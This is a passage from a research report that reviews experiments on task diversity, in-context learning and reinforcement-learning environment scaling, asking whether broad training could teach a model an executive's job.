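The result about mixtures supports wide training, and it may extend to tasks made of several steps. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers tasks with T steps, each of which can take one of D forms, giving D^T possible tasks. It proves that a suitable learner needs only about D × ln(100 × D × T) randomly chosen training tasks to handle nearly all of them, given plenty of data on each training task and some worked examples of each new one. With ten forms and five steps, about 85 training tasks would be enough for nearly all of the 100,000 possible tasks.

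In one of their experiments, a transformer had to work out from examples which two of ten binary digits determined the answer. When it saw only inputs and answers, it did little better than chance on new pairs of digits, however many pairs it had trained on. When the examples also showed the intermediate steps, it solved new pairs almost perfectly. The choice of training tasks mattered too, and a badly chosen set could fail even if it included nearly every possible task. If a chief executive's job consists of familiar steps in unfamiliar combinations, a modest number of training environments might be enough to teach it, but few records of business decisions show the intermediate steps.

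### The threshold experiment

A model may memorise its training tasks instead of finding a general method, even when the tasks contain enough information to find one. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested when this happens. Each task was a list of eight random weights. A transformer saw up to 16 examples, each with eight numbers and their weighted sum plus noise, and had to predict the sum for the next eight numbers.

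The researchers trained models on different numbers of tasks, up to about a million, but kept the total at 128 million sequences of examples. They compared each model with two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor uses only the tasks in the training set and relies most on those that fit the examples, so it is the best possible predictor for the training tasks. The general predictor, ridge regression, can use any list of weights and is the best possible for new tasks.

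With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it behaved more like the general predictor. To find the threshold, Raventós and colleagues gave the models more data on the same tasks. The threshold lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Extra data made the model more like the memorising predictor below this threshold, but more like the general predictor above it, even though memorising would have given a better training score.

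This is close to a demonstration that variety can make a general method easier to learn than separate tricks. The total amount of training stayed the same, as a fair test requires. Eight tasks are enough to cover all eight directions, but the threshold was about 2,000 times that many. However, the threshold rose only in proportion to the number of weights, roughly doubling from 8 weights to 16 and again from 16 to 32, while the range of possible tasks grows far faster.

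The new tasks were still regressions from the same source as the old ones, which this report calls new instances of a trained kind, so the experiment has little bearing on far transfer. Larger models could also need more variety in their training tasks. A smaller transformer had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and making it wider or deeper raised the threshold. Widening the main model did not raise its threshold, so extrapolating to language models would be risky.

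### How different the tasks are

Later experiments reproduced the shift from memorising to generalising in other toy problems. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports it in several settings, including one with balls and urns, and *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports it for sequences in which each item depends on the one before. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) explains the threshold by how fast the parts of the network that memorise learn relative to the parts that generalise.

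A model can also learn to generalise and then lose that ability. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) repeats the regression test and reports that a transformer trained on 32 tasks first came close to the general predictor and then moved to the memorising one. Raventós and colleagues had seen the same thing below their threshold. A developer who repeats a limited set of environments too often might therefore train away some of the model's earlier generality.

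Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, varied both the number of tasks and how different they were. Each task was a ten-dimensional vector of fixed length, and the models trained only on vectors within a certain angle of a central one. Up to about 120 degrees, a model did well on new vectors inside the trained region and badly on those outside it. Above that angle, it did well everywhere, including on vectors pointing almost opposite the central one. With noise, the threshold rose to about 135 degrees.

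Goddard and colleagues identified three outcomes across 480 models with different angles and up to 2,048 tasks. Some models memorised their tasks, some handled new tasks only if they resembled the trained ones, and some handled any task. The second outcome is the worrying one for wide training, because a developer could train on a very large number of similar tasks and still get it. For example, the ten thousand years of software projects that Barnett and colleagues have in mind might produce a model that can take on any software project but little else.

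Kwon and colleagues suggest that a transformer succeeds outside its trained region because the new tasks still lie within the span of the trained directions. That can't fully explain the 120-degree change, since enough arrows from even a narrow region span all ten dimensions. How strongly the training tasks use each direction probably matters too, and ν measures this in the linear case.

A single closely related task can matter more than the total number. Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, trained small transformers on 1 to 16 kinds of arithmetic task for the same number of steps, then gave them 20 examples of a new one, subtracting 1 from a number. Accuracy after fine-tuning was:

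| Training before the new task | Accuracy on subtracting 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 4 kinds of task | 0.3% |
| 8 kinds, including adding 1 | 72% |
| The same 8 without adding 1 | 17% |
| 16 kinds, including adding 1 | 21% |
| The same 16 with twice the training | 36% |

Each figure averages only three runs, which varied a lot, and with 16 kinds of task the model trained less on each. But the model trained on eight kinds got 8 percent on modular addition, 1 percent on least common multiples and 0 percent on sorting. In these experiments, training on the task of adding 1 helped more than all the other variety combined.

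### The price of variety

A model trained on a wide range of tasks may also need more evidence about each new one. In experiments by Goddard and colleagues, narrowly trained models beat ordinary least squares, a standard general method, when they had only a few examples of a task like those in training, because their training had already ruled out most possible answers. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes Azizian and Hasan's proof of a general trade-off, in which widening the range of training tasks makes a model more robust to unfamiliar tasks but less efficient with its examples. A chief executive gets few examples of anything, so this loss of efficiency could be substantial.

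### Measuring diversity in advance

The theorems assume that the tasks share structure. Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that the shared stage is exactly the same for the training tasks and the new task. Whether running a chair firm shares such a stage with forecasting and simulated bargaining is an empirical question about business that a proof can't answer.

Even if it does, a developer can't calculate ν before training. The calculation requires both the true shared stage, which training is supposed to discover, and a description of the new tasks. Counting tasks is easier, but the arithmetic experiments show that a count can be misleading. Raventós and colleagues also write that it is unclear how to divide a collection of text into tasks.

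More data may not solve this either. In *When More Data Doesn't Help*, Hanneke and Xu (2026) study a learner with data from many sources, some more informative than others about the target task. They prove that a method that uses only the data can't always match one that is also given information about which sources to trust, however many examples each source provides. Their proof uses an artificial worst case with an enormous number of sources, so real collections of environments may be easier. But they conclude that a method that works in every case requires outside knowledge, such as which sources are most relevant to the target.

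A developer could check for a missing direction after training. In the price-rise example, the analyst could fit the ten scores to the 100 cases and see whether the remaining error was larger than the noise. This check requires knowing how large the noise is. After a few dozen big decisions, each judged two years later, it would be very hard to tell whether an executive's bad results came from a missing skill or bad luck.

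## What language models learned from predicting text

Defenders of wide RL take the abilities of language models as evidence that training on enough variety produces general skills. But the training text may have contained close equivalents of most of the tests used to measure those abilities. If so, language models give less reason to expect that wide RL could teach a model to do a chief executive's job, because nobody can build training environments that closely resemble that job.

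### Why prediction can reward more than word statistics

Sutskever gave Greenberg an intuitive argument for the first view in *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (2022). Suppose the next word on the last page of a mystery novel is the culprit's name, and there are five suspects. A model that has only kept track of the names might give each a probability of 0.2, for a penalty of 1.61. A model that has worked out the solution might give the right name a probability of 0.9, for a penalty of 0.11. A model has to use the plot to predict that word well.

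In a 100,000-word novel, however, deduction lowers the penalty by an average of only 0.000015 per word, whereas better grammar lowers it almost everywhere. Training should therefore favour deduction only if it improves prediction in a great many texts.

A table of prices is a simpler case. Suppose a document lists houses in one town at $150,000 for 50 square metres and $240,000 for 80, and the next row starts with 60. The best continuation is $180,000, because every house costs $3,000 per square metre. To predict well across many such tables, the model needs to work out the relation between size and price from the rows in its input. It can't get the answer by counting which numbers usually follow "60" in other documents, or by storing the price per square metre in its weights, because the next document may describe a town where that price is $5,000. Working out the relation from the input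 is in-context learning, and training on prediction encourages it whenever documents follow rules that differ from one document to the next.

### A board inside a network

Researchers can test whether a network tracks the situation behind a text by choosing a situation simple enough to check. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) used Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each new disc flips any opposing discs it encloses in a line, and a move is legal only if it flips at least one. A written record of a game lists the squares the players chose but not the colours of the discs, which can change many times, so a reader has to work out the whole board to know which moves are legal.

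The network learned only from such lists. According to *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), it had eight layers, a vocabulary of 60 squares and no information about the rules. Its training games consisted of random legal moves, so it could learn what was allowed but not how to win. It proposed legal moves almost every time. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that it did so even in unfamiliar branches of the game, where it could not have memorised the sequence.

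The researchers then trained probes, small separate models, to read the state of each square from the network's internal numbers, and the probes succeeded. A probe can pick up information that a network never uses, so the researchers also altered the internal numbers to represent a different board. In at least some situations, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the work with seven language models. They recovered the board layout with up to 99 percent accuracy and found that different models had learned similar features.

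So prediction can produce an internal model of something that the text never describes. But Othello is an unusually favourable case, because the moves determine the board completely and every game follows the same rules. By contrast, the chair firm's records leave out most of what its customers and rivals were thinking. The experiment also isn't evidence of transfer to other games, since the network can't represent a chess move.

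### What GPT-1 and GPT-2 measured

Evidence about transfer has to come from models trained on broader text. The GPT-1 and GPT-2 papers support only part of Amodei's claim that models began to generalise when training moved from narrow to broad text.

*Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* introduced GPT-1, which Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues at OpenAI trained on more than 7,000 unpublished books in genres such as fantasy and romance. They then trained it further on labelled examples of each test task, and it beat the previous best results on 9 of 12 tasks. To find out how much the books had contributed, they trained the same kind of network on the labelled examples alone. It averaged 59.9, compared with 74.7 for the pre-trained model. Pre-training raised the score from 30.9 to 82.0 on judging how similar two sentences were, but only from 53.8 to 56.0 on one test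 of whether a sentence follows from another.

Training on narrow text therefore transferred quite well, provided that the model also got labelled examples. Amodei was talking about a different measure, how well models trained on one kind of text predict other kinds. He told Patel that his colleagues had tested this and that gains on fiction didn't carry over well. The GPT-1 paper reports prediction scores only for the books, so its results can't be used to check his claim.

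Radford, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on the text of about 8 million web documents that Reddit users had linked to and rated well (*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, 2019). Without further training, the model set new records on 7 of the 8 other collections of text they tested it on.

The models also got bigger. The researchers trained models of four sizes on the same documents, so size explains the differences in their results. The smallest matched GPT-1 in size and beat the previous best results on four of ten measures. The largest, 13 times bigger, did so on nine. Amodei's account is plausible, and he had seen OpenAI's internal measurements, but the paper's main results don't include GPT-1, so they can't show how much the broader text added.

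GPT-2 was also much better at predicting text than at doing tasks. Its summaries of news articles scored 21.4 on a standard measure, compared with 21.0 for three sentences picked at random from each article. It correctly answered 4.1 percent of a set of factual questions.

### GPT-3 and learning from the input

GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Its developers tested whether it could pick up a task from examples in its input. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes five artificial puzzles in which the model had to recover a distorted word. In one, a random space or punctuation mark separated each letter from the next, so that "succession" became "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". The table gives the percentage of words the model recovered with no examples, one example and 100 examples.

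| Puzzle | No examples | 1 example | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove inserted characters | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Unscramble all but the first two and last two letters | 8.9 | 25.9 | 39.7 |
| Restore a word whose letters have been rotated | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Unscramble all but the first and last letters | 2.3 | 8.6 | 15.1 |
| Restore a reversed word | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The weights stayed the same throughout, so the examples in the input caused the improvement. They might have taught the model a new task or indicated which of many tasks from its training text it should perform. Only learning a new task would help much in a situation that no text has described. According to the paper, such odd puzzles are unlikely to have appeared in the training text, but this can't be confirmed. Raventós and colleagues could tell a memorising method from a general one in their regression experiment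 because they had chosen every training task, which isn't possible with text collected from the web.

The arithmetic results are similarly mixed. When its input included examples, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right and 80 percent of three-digit ones. Its developers searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit sums and found only 17, so it hadn't memorised most of the answers. Many of its mistakes came from not carrying a 1, which suggests it was attempting the calculation.

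But GPT-3's accuracy fell to about 25 percent on four-digit sums and 10 percent on five-digit sums. If it had used one procedure for every length, with an independent chance of a slip at each digit, its three-digit score would imply about 93 percent accuracy per digit. At that rate, it would have got about 75 percent of four-digit sums and 69 percent of five-digit sums right. The much steeper fall suggests that what it had learned worked best on the short sums that people write most often, though long sums may also be harder for other reasons.

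### The coverage explanation

In the GPT-2 paper, Radford and colleagues expected a model trained on broad text to learn many tasks because people demonstrate those tasks in ordinary writing. An English article may quote a French sentence and then translate it, for instance, and a model that predicts the article well has to predict the translation. They didn't claim that the text would teach a general skill from which others would follow. They had removed pages in other languages, but about 10 megabytes of French remained in the 40 gigabytes of text. GPT-2 could translate French into English, but poorly. It scored 11.5 on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, while the best system trained without paired translations scored 33.5.

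By this reasoning, a broad collection of text helps because it contains more kinds of demonstrations. The RL equivalent would be a set of environments that already includes something close to the target job. Patel's suggestion that pre-training amounts to practice on almost everything is therefore close to what OpenAI's researchers had in mind when they built GPT-2.

Training text can cover a task in this sense without containing copies of the test questions. Radford and colleagues checked the test collections for runs of eight words that also appeared in GPT-2's training text, and found that an average of 3.2 percent did. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, leaving out every example with any overlap lowered accuracy only from 63.2 to 62.9 percent. However, a search for matching words finds only copies. The training text could still contain thousands of differently worded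 questions that call for the same steps as a test question, and a model that answered it correctly would then be solving a new instance of a familiar kind of problem.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested coverage more directly in *Embers of Autoregression*. They argued that a model trained to predict text should do better when the task or the answer is common in text than when it is rare, even if the logic is the same. One task was to decode a cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of messages when the answer was a likely English sentence and 13 percent when it was an unlikely one. A general decoding procedure would have worked equally well on both. In 2024 the same researchers tested o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason using RL. It did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, but it still did worse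 when the answer was unlikely.

### Pre-training on data without words

Pre-training a model on material that can't contain the answers separates coverage from transfer more cleanly. *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes mixing computer code into the training text as established practice, partly because researchers think code teaches models to combine steps. But public code comes with comments and documentation, so a model trained on it also learns from people's explanations, whereas the output of cellular automata contains none.

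A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at the same time according to a fixed rule. In Lee, Han and colleagues' *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), each grid was 12 by 12 cells, and each cell was in one of ten states. A small random network set each cell's next state from its current state and those of its eight neighbours. Each sequence of grids used a different network, so a language model had to infer the rule from the earlier grids to predict the next one.

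Lee and colleagues trained models with 400 million to 3 billion weights on 164 million tokens of these sequences, then on ordinary text, code or mathematics. They measured prediction by perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as uncertain of the next token as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely options. In the main comparisons, training on the automata first lowered perplexity by 4 to 6 percent. For the largest model, this gain lasted through 98 billion tokens of text, although the automata made up less than 0.2 percent of its training. Training on the automata also helped more than training on an extra 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text at the same stage.

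The gains on reasoning were less consistent. Lee and colleagues gave models with 1.6 billion weights several attempts at each question and counted it as solved if any attempt was correct. On school mathematics problems, the automata raised the success rate with 32 attempts per question from 36.6 to 37.9 percent. On BigBench-Lite, a collection of language and reasoning tasks, the rate with four attempts rose from 25.9 to 36.5 percent. On a coding test, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

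Most of the benefit came from the attention layers, the parts of a transformer that bring information forward from earlier in the input. When Lee and colleagues reset those layers to random values before the text stage, the models lost more of the gain than when any other layers were reset. They also counted induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and retrieve the token that followed it. Models trained on automata had 22 times as many as untrained models. Models trained on text develop induction heads too, which makes the comparison less impressive, but it does show that a model can acquire a basic tool for in-context learning from data with no words in it.

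Jiang and colleagues used even simpler material, such as sorting lists, removing duplicates and balancing brackets. Their smallest experiments show how specific the effects can be. They trained two-layer networks on one procedure and then on a test task, with these average accuracies in percent:

| Training before the test task | Recalling an item from a list | Addition | Addition with digits reversed | Sorting |
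|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 59.1 | 76.4 | 82.7 |
| Removing duplicates | 18.9 | 53.4 | 44.6 | 93.5 |
| Cellular automaton | 10.5 | 69.6 | 91.0 | 76.9 |
| Attention layers from the duplicates model, other main layers from the automaton model | 94.4 | 80.3 | 82.9 | 99.4 |

Training on removing duplicates helped with sorting but lowered accuracy on reversed addition by 32 points, an example of negative transfer. The combined network beat the untrained one on all four tasks, so the two kinds of practice had taught compatible skills, but the researchers had to combine them by hand. Training on shuffled sequences gave no benefit, so the order in the data mattered, not just the extra training.

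Jiang and colleagues used larger models and ordinary data, and needed very little of this abstract data. After training on 2.1 million tokens of it, a model matched the usual prediction score on web text with 55 percent of the usual amount of text. For code, it needed 67 percent, and for mathematics, 86 percent after 10.4 million abstract tokens. Adding more abstract data didn't always help. Models with up to 1.3 billion weights also improved.

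Coverage can't explain these results, since a sequence of coloured grids contains no school mathematics. Learning to predict one kind of data can help with another that looks nothing like it. But most of the benefit was that models learned from text faster, and they still needed billions of tokens of it. Both groups also found that the best abstract data depended on the target. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the best automata for code were simpler than the best ones for web text. The models were also small, since GPT-3, from 2020, was nearly 60 times larger than the largest model in either study.

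### Unpublished physics and robots

Current models can do far more than these, on problems whose answers nobody has published. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collects 50 research calculations from theoretical physicists. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less, and specialists in neighbouring fields considerably longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 with web access, at an average cost of under $3 each, and 46 without it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 either way. Several of Astra's answers looked wrong at first, but the experts then found mistakes in their own solutions.

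Most of the problems adapt a known method to a new case. One is to redo a published calculation about a black hole in five-dimensional spacetime for the four-dimensional case. A solver has to find or reconstruct the equations, change them correctly and write a program to solve them. Many problems depend on formulas that the question doesn't supply, yet most models did almost as well without web access. Chandra and colleagues infer that models have memorised large parts of the physics literature.

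Both explanations therefore seem to apply. The training text covered the formulas, but no published text contained the answers, so the models also had to adapt what they had memorised. They did this across 11 areas of physics, and Chandra and colleagues doubt that any one physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the problems.

In some of the errors, the model fell back on a published version of the problem. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and the Chinese model GLM 5.3 used the five-dimensional formulas in the four-dimensional problem. Opus once used the starting values from a paper instead of those in the question. These errors resemble the ones McCoy and colleagues predicted, but they happened when the models could search the web. Opus didn't repeat its mistake without web access, so the paper it had looked up probably caused that one.

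The problems were also well defined from the start. Chandra and colleagues say that, in their experience, current models aren't good at choosing interesting problems or at switching to an easier one when the original proves too hard, but they didn't measure this. The ability to choose problems matters for the comparison with a chief executive, who spends much of their time deciding what the company should work on.

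Robots are a harder test because text covers them unevenly. People often write about walking to a kitchen and picking up a cup, but hardly anyone writes down how each joint should move from moment to moment. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervise a controller that has already learned to move. This is roughly what we would expect if performance depended on how well text covers a task. But newer models are substantially better at adjusting their strategies and at turning what the robot senses into suitable actions, which would be surprising if text prediction had produced only a store of familiar answers.

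### What undisclosed training data hides

OpenAI's researchers had collected GPT-2's training text themselves, so they could search it for their test questions. Outsiders can't search the training text of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Chandra and colleagues used unpublished problems to get around this, but some of the physicists had used AI tools while solving them, so answers may have leaked to the developers. Even if no answers leaked, the training data could have included many similar exercises in moving a calculation from five dimensions to four.

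The physics and robot results can't be credited to text prediction alone either, because developers now follow pre-training with RL and rarely say which environments they used. If some of those environments included physics calculations, the models had practised that kind of task directly. People outside the companies can't calculate a transfer ratio for these models because they don't know which tasks the models were trained on.

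A developer could test the precedent properly by removing everything about one subject, such as negotiating supply contracts, from its training text and environments and replacing it with the same amount of other material. It could then train a second model on the changed data and compare the two at negotiating. If the second model did almost as well, the first model's skill had not depended much on coverage of that subject. Lee et al. and Jiang et al. had this kind of control over their data, but their models were too small to attempt most of an executive's work. Companies with large enough models would have to pay for a second training run and then publish what they had removed.

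## Experiments that vary the number of training environments

The most direct way to test the effect of training on many kinds of task is to vary how many kinds there are while keeping the total amount of training the same. Researchers first ran such experiments on video games, because a program can generate as many levels as they want.

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe et al., OpenAI, 2019) tested models on new levels of CoinRun, a simple platform game. The models did much worse on these than on the levels they had trained on, and some of that gap remained even after training on 16,000 levels. Results were similar on Procgen, a set of 16 games that OpenAI released the following year. In some of these games, a model needed about 10,000 training levels before it played new levels as well as the ones it had trained on.

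A new CoinRun level is still the same kind of task that the agent trained on, though. DeepMind's XLand (2021) came closer to testing new kinds of task, because it varied the rules and goals as well as the layout. After practising about 700,000 simple games in simulated 3D worlds, its agents could take part in hide and seek and capture the flag without training on either. But these agents had practised the full range of training games, so we can't tell from this result how much the variety contributed.

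Language models gave researchers an easier way to vary the kind of task. In instruction tuning, a model learns to follow written instructions by imitating correct answers. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (2022) used more than 1,600 language tasks, and later researchers cite it as evidence that adding new tasks helps more than adding more examples of existing tasks.

### Four hundred kinds of puzzle

*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison et al., 2026) varied the number of training environments in RL. Its 400 handwritten environments each generate one kind of problem and check the answers with a program. The problems include sorting a list of numbers, solving a Sudoku, and finding a route through a network that visits every point once. The model can't run code, so it has to reason its way to each answer.

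Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. In the calculus environment, for example, a program picks a function, differentiates it and asks the model to recover the original from the derivative. The program then differentiates the model's answer and compares the result with that derivative.

The environments in RLVE also adjust their difficulty. RL needs problems that a model solves only some of the time, so a fixed set stops being useful once the model has mastered it, and a very hard set wastes most of the attempts. Each environment starts at level 0, which for a sorting task means sorting about three numbers. When the model has made at least 128 attempts at the hardest level so far and got 90 percent of them right, the environment adds a harder level. The environment draws new problems evenly from the four most recent levels.

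Zeng and colleagues compared this with a fixed range of levels from 0 to 20, which consistently did worse, probably because any single range is too easy for some environments and too hard for others. After 400 training steps, the hardest level that models had reached varied from 0 to 12 across environments.

To test the effect of variety, the researchers set aside 50 of the 400 kinds of problem and generated 50 problems of each, for a total of 2,500. They chose training sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 kinds from the other 350, with each larger set containing the smaller ones. The smallest set contained only multiplication. The next added division, sorting and a number game, and the set of 16 added problems such as finding the shortest route through a network. The researchers trained four models on each set in the same way, three with 1.5 billion weights and one with 7 billion.

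Larger sets of environments consistently gave higher accuracy on the 50 unpractised kinds of problem, for all four models. A lack of data can't explain the smaller sets' poorer results, because the multiplication environment can generate unlimited new problems. But those problems all require much the same procedure. A model that practises only multiplication gets better at carrying digits and probably learns little about backtracking from a dead end.

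The experiment can't show where adding more kinds of environments stops helping, because it tested no set sizes between 16 and 256. It also used only one selection of environments at each size, so a lucky choice could have affected the results.

### How new the held-out puzzles were

Zeng and colleagues picked the 50 held-out kinds at random from the same collection as the training kinds, and several closely resembled kinds in the training set of 256. For instance, the training set included sorting with one stack, and the test included sorting with two. The models were also tested on one version of the Skyscraper puzzle after practising another, and on finding one network inside another after practising matching two whole networks.

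This is near transfer. Some of the improvement may also come from better coverage, because a set of 256 kinds is much more likely than a set of 16 to include one similar to any given test. The same doubt applies to text prediction. Comparing the gains on held-out kinds that had a close relative in training with the gains on those that didn't would help show how much of the improvement comes from coverage.

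A second experiment used tests from outside the collection. Zeng and colleagues started with ProRL-1.5B-v2, a model that its developers had already trained for more than 20,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. The model had almost stopped improving after this training, which used about 136,000 problems in mathematics, coding, logic and other subjects. Training it for about 1,100 more hours on all 400 puzzle environments raised its average score on six benchmarks of mathematics, programming and logic by 3.37 points, while continuing the original training for 3,600 hours raised it by 0.49 points.

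Contest mathematics is further from sorting and Sudoku than one Skyscraper puzzle is from another, so this result is better evidence of a shared skill. It is weaker evidence about variety, because the two kinds of training differed in more than the number of environments. The puzzles were new to the model and adjusted to its ability, while it had already trained at length on the original problems. Zeng and colleagues also trained a different model for the same number of steps on either the puzzles or DeepMath-103K, a collection of about 103,000 mathematics problems. Training on the puzzles led to scores about 2 points higher on average, but the two sets again differed in difficulty as well as variety.

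### From puzzles to office tools

*Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used tasks that look more like office work. Each environment combines a database with tools, which are small programs a model can call to read or change the records, for example to book a flight. Language models built 1,978 of these environments using web data and descriptions of real online services. The tasks take more than 20 turns on average.

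The researchers increased the number of training environments from 0 to 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and 1,978. They tested the resulting models on web search, database work, airline customer service and long exchanges that require several tools. The average score rose from 18.4 to 38.5 percent. Most of the improvement came by 500 environments, with large jumps from 10 to 100 and from 100 to 500.

The average combines very uneven gains. The web search score rose from 7 to 47 percent, which accounts for about half of the total gain. On MCP-Mark, a benchmark of work with real software, the 8-billion-weight model improved from 4.8 to 19.1 percent at handling a Postgres database. But even after training on nearly two thousand environments, it had very little skill with some common programs. It solved only 4.4 percent of tasks on the code-sharing site GitHub and 3.6 percent in the note-taking program Notion,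 up from zero, and its score for controlling a web browser stayed at 4 percent. A version with 14 billion weights got the same scores on GitHub, Notion and browser tasks.

Some of the curve's rise may also come from imitation rather than from adding environments. The score at zero environments matches that of the original Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights, but the models Dong and colleagues trained with RL had first learned to imitate 40,000 worked examples from a stronger model. The researchers also don't report keeping the total amount of training fixed as they added environments, so this is weaker evidence that variety helps than the RLVE experiment.

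DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, tested a much larger model in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). It had an AI agent build 1,827 environments with 4,417 tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check. One task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou that never repeats a city, hotel or restaurant and follows a set of budget rules. To test whether this training transfers, DeepSeek took a version of the model that had not yet been through RL and trained it only on these tasks. The model improved on three tool-use benchmarks whose environments it had not trained in. RL on coding and search alone did not improve those scores.

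The coding and search collections in the final training mix were far larger, at about 25,000 and 50,000 tasks, so a large supply of practice tasks evidently isn't enough. But the built environments were also more like the tests, since both involve calling unfamiliar tools to satisfy a list of requirements. DeepSeek's comparison can't show whether the environments' variety or their resemblance to the tests mattered more.

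### Fewer environments, better results

Comparing the number of environments can be misleading when different groups built them. *ENVFACTORY* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained in its own 85 environments with models trained on two larger collections, Agent World Model and *EnvScaler* (2026). The table gives average scores on several tool-use benchmarks for two sizes of Qwen3.

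| Training collection | Environments | Tasks | 4 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 24.1 | 29.2 |
| Agent World Model | 526 | 3,315 | 25.5 | 28.7 |
| EnvScaler | 191 | 11,572 | 29.6 | 32.7 |
| EnvFactory | 85 | 2,575 | 30.8 | 33.4 |

The smallest collection gave the best averages, and the one with the most environments made the larger model slightly worse. The table doesn't show that fewer environments are better, because the collections differ in many other ways. Xu and colleagues rewrote their tasks to sound like real requests, for example by omitting details a model could infer, and they checked that each environment ran properly. Their training also caused some negative transfer. The larger model's score on telecoms customer service fell from 21.9 to 13.2 percent, although its overall average rose.

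Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* by using the same pipeline to generate problems for four coding environments. In the first, a model has to write a program that turns given inputs into given outputs. In the other three, it predicts a program's output, works out which input produced a given output, or finds an input that makes a program fail a test.

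One model trained on 20,000 problems from the first environment, and another trained on 5,000 from each of the four environments. The second did better on mathematics, which neither had practised. On coding problems, it was slightly less likely to succeed with a single attempt but more likely to succeed at least once in ten attempts. Sancaktar and colleagues had also increased the number of real coding problems from 25,000 to 81,000, which made little difference. That increase helped less than splitting 20,000 problems among the four environments, even though all four involve the same short programs.

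### When more kinds make a model worse

Adding environments doesn't always help. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, assembled 200 visual environments, such as a grid the model has to move through. They kept the computing budget fixed and increased the number of kinds of environment. Performance went up and down as the number grew.

Part of the interference between tasks came from the pictures. Zhu and colleagues made a second version of one set of environments that described each picture in words. With text, models that each practised a single environment averaged 70.4, and one model that practised them all scored 69.5. With pictures, the scores were 48.4 and 43.2. Both versions had the same rules, so the tasks themselves weren't incompatible, but practising all of them together lowered the score much more with pictures.

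The researchers measured this interference by comparing how different environments would change a model's weights. If two tasks change the weights in roughly opposite directions, training on both can undo some of the progress on each.

The researchers then looked for a better mix of training environments. They used a language model to split recorded attempts into small abilities, such as finding the target's position, and ended up with 72 core abilities across the 200 environments. They built a training set one environment at a time, favouring environments that added new abilities and penalising those that resembled the ones already chosen or whose training updates conflicted with theirs. Thirty environments were enough to cover all 72 abilities.

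The next table gives results on held-out environments for a model with 4 billion weights. Some tasks need only one answer, and others take several turns.

| Training set | Kinds | One-answer tasks | Several-turn tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 13.8 | 9.5 |
| Full collection | 200 | 17.6 | 8.3 |
| Random selection | 30 | 17.9 | 7.1 |
| Selected, ignoring resemblance | 41 | 18.6 | 11.0 |
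| Selected, ignoring conflict | 34 | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Selected using both penalties | 30 | 21.0 | 12.2 |

Training on the 30 selected environments worked better than training on all 200 or on 30 random ones, so the improvement didn't come just from using a smaller set. Ignoring conflict was especially damaging on tasks with several turns. However, the computing budget was the same for each set, so each environment in the full collection got less than a sixth of the practice it would get in a set of 30. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that some environments may have had too little training, and a larger budget could favour the full collection.

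With the selected set, the model gained 24.6 points on one-answer tasks in the environments it had practised and 7.2 in the held-out ones, which gives a rough transfer ratio of 0.3. On several-turn tasks the ratio was 0.2. The average score on three general tests of image understanding rose by only 0.7 points, less than a thirtieth of the gain on the trained one-answer tasks. The benefit therefore shrank quickly once the tests stopped resembling the training environments.

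### Why the gains shrink

As training environments are added, performance can level off because the model has learned nearly all it can, or because the new environments mostly repeat the old ones. Adding different kinds of environments should still help in the second case, but won't help much in the first.

In EnvFactory, Xu and colleagues trained on 50, 75 and 85 environments and found that the second increase helped less than the first. They suggest that this was because the later environments overlapped with earlier ones. But the first increase added 25 environments and the second only 10, so we would expect a smaller gain even if every environment were equally useful.

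*Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (Xiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence of repetition. The group, which included researchers from Alibaba's Qwen team, trained a small Qwen3 model on 50 separate reasoning environments and raised its average score on outside benchmarks from 49.2 to 50.2. Training on 300 environments instead raised the average only to 50.4.

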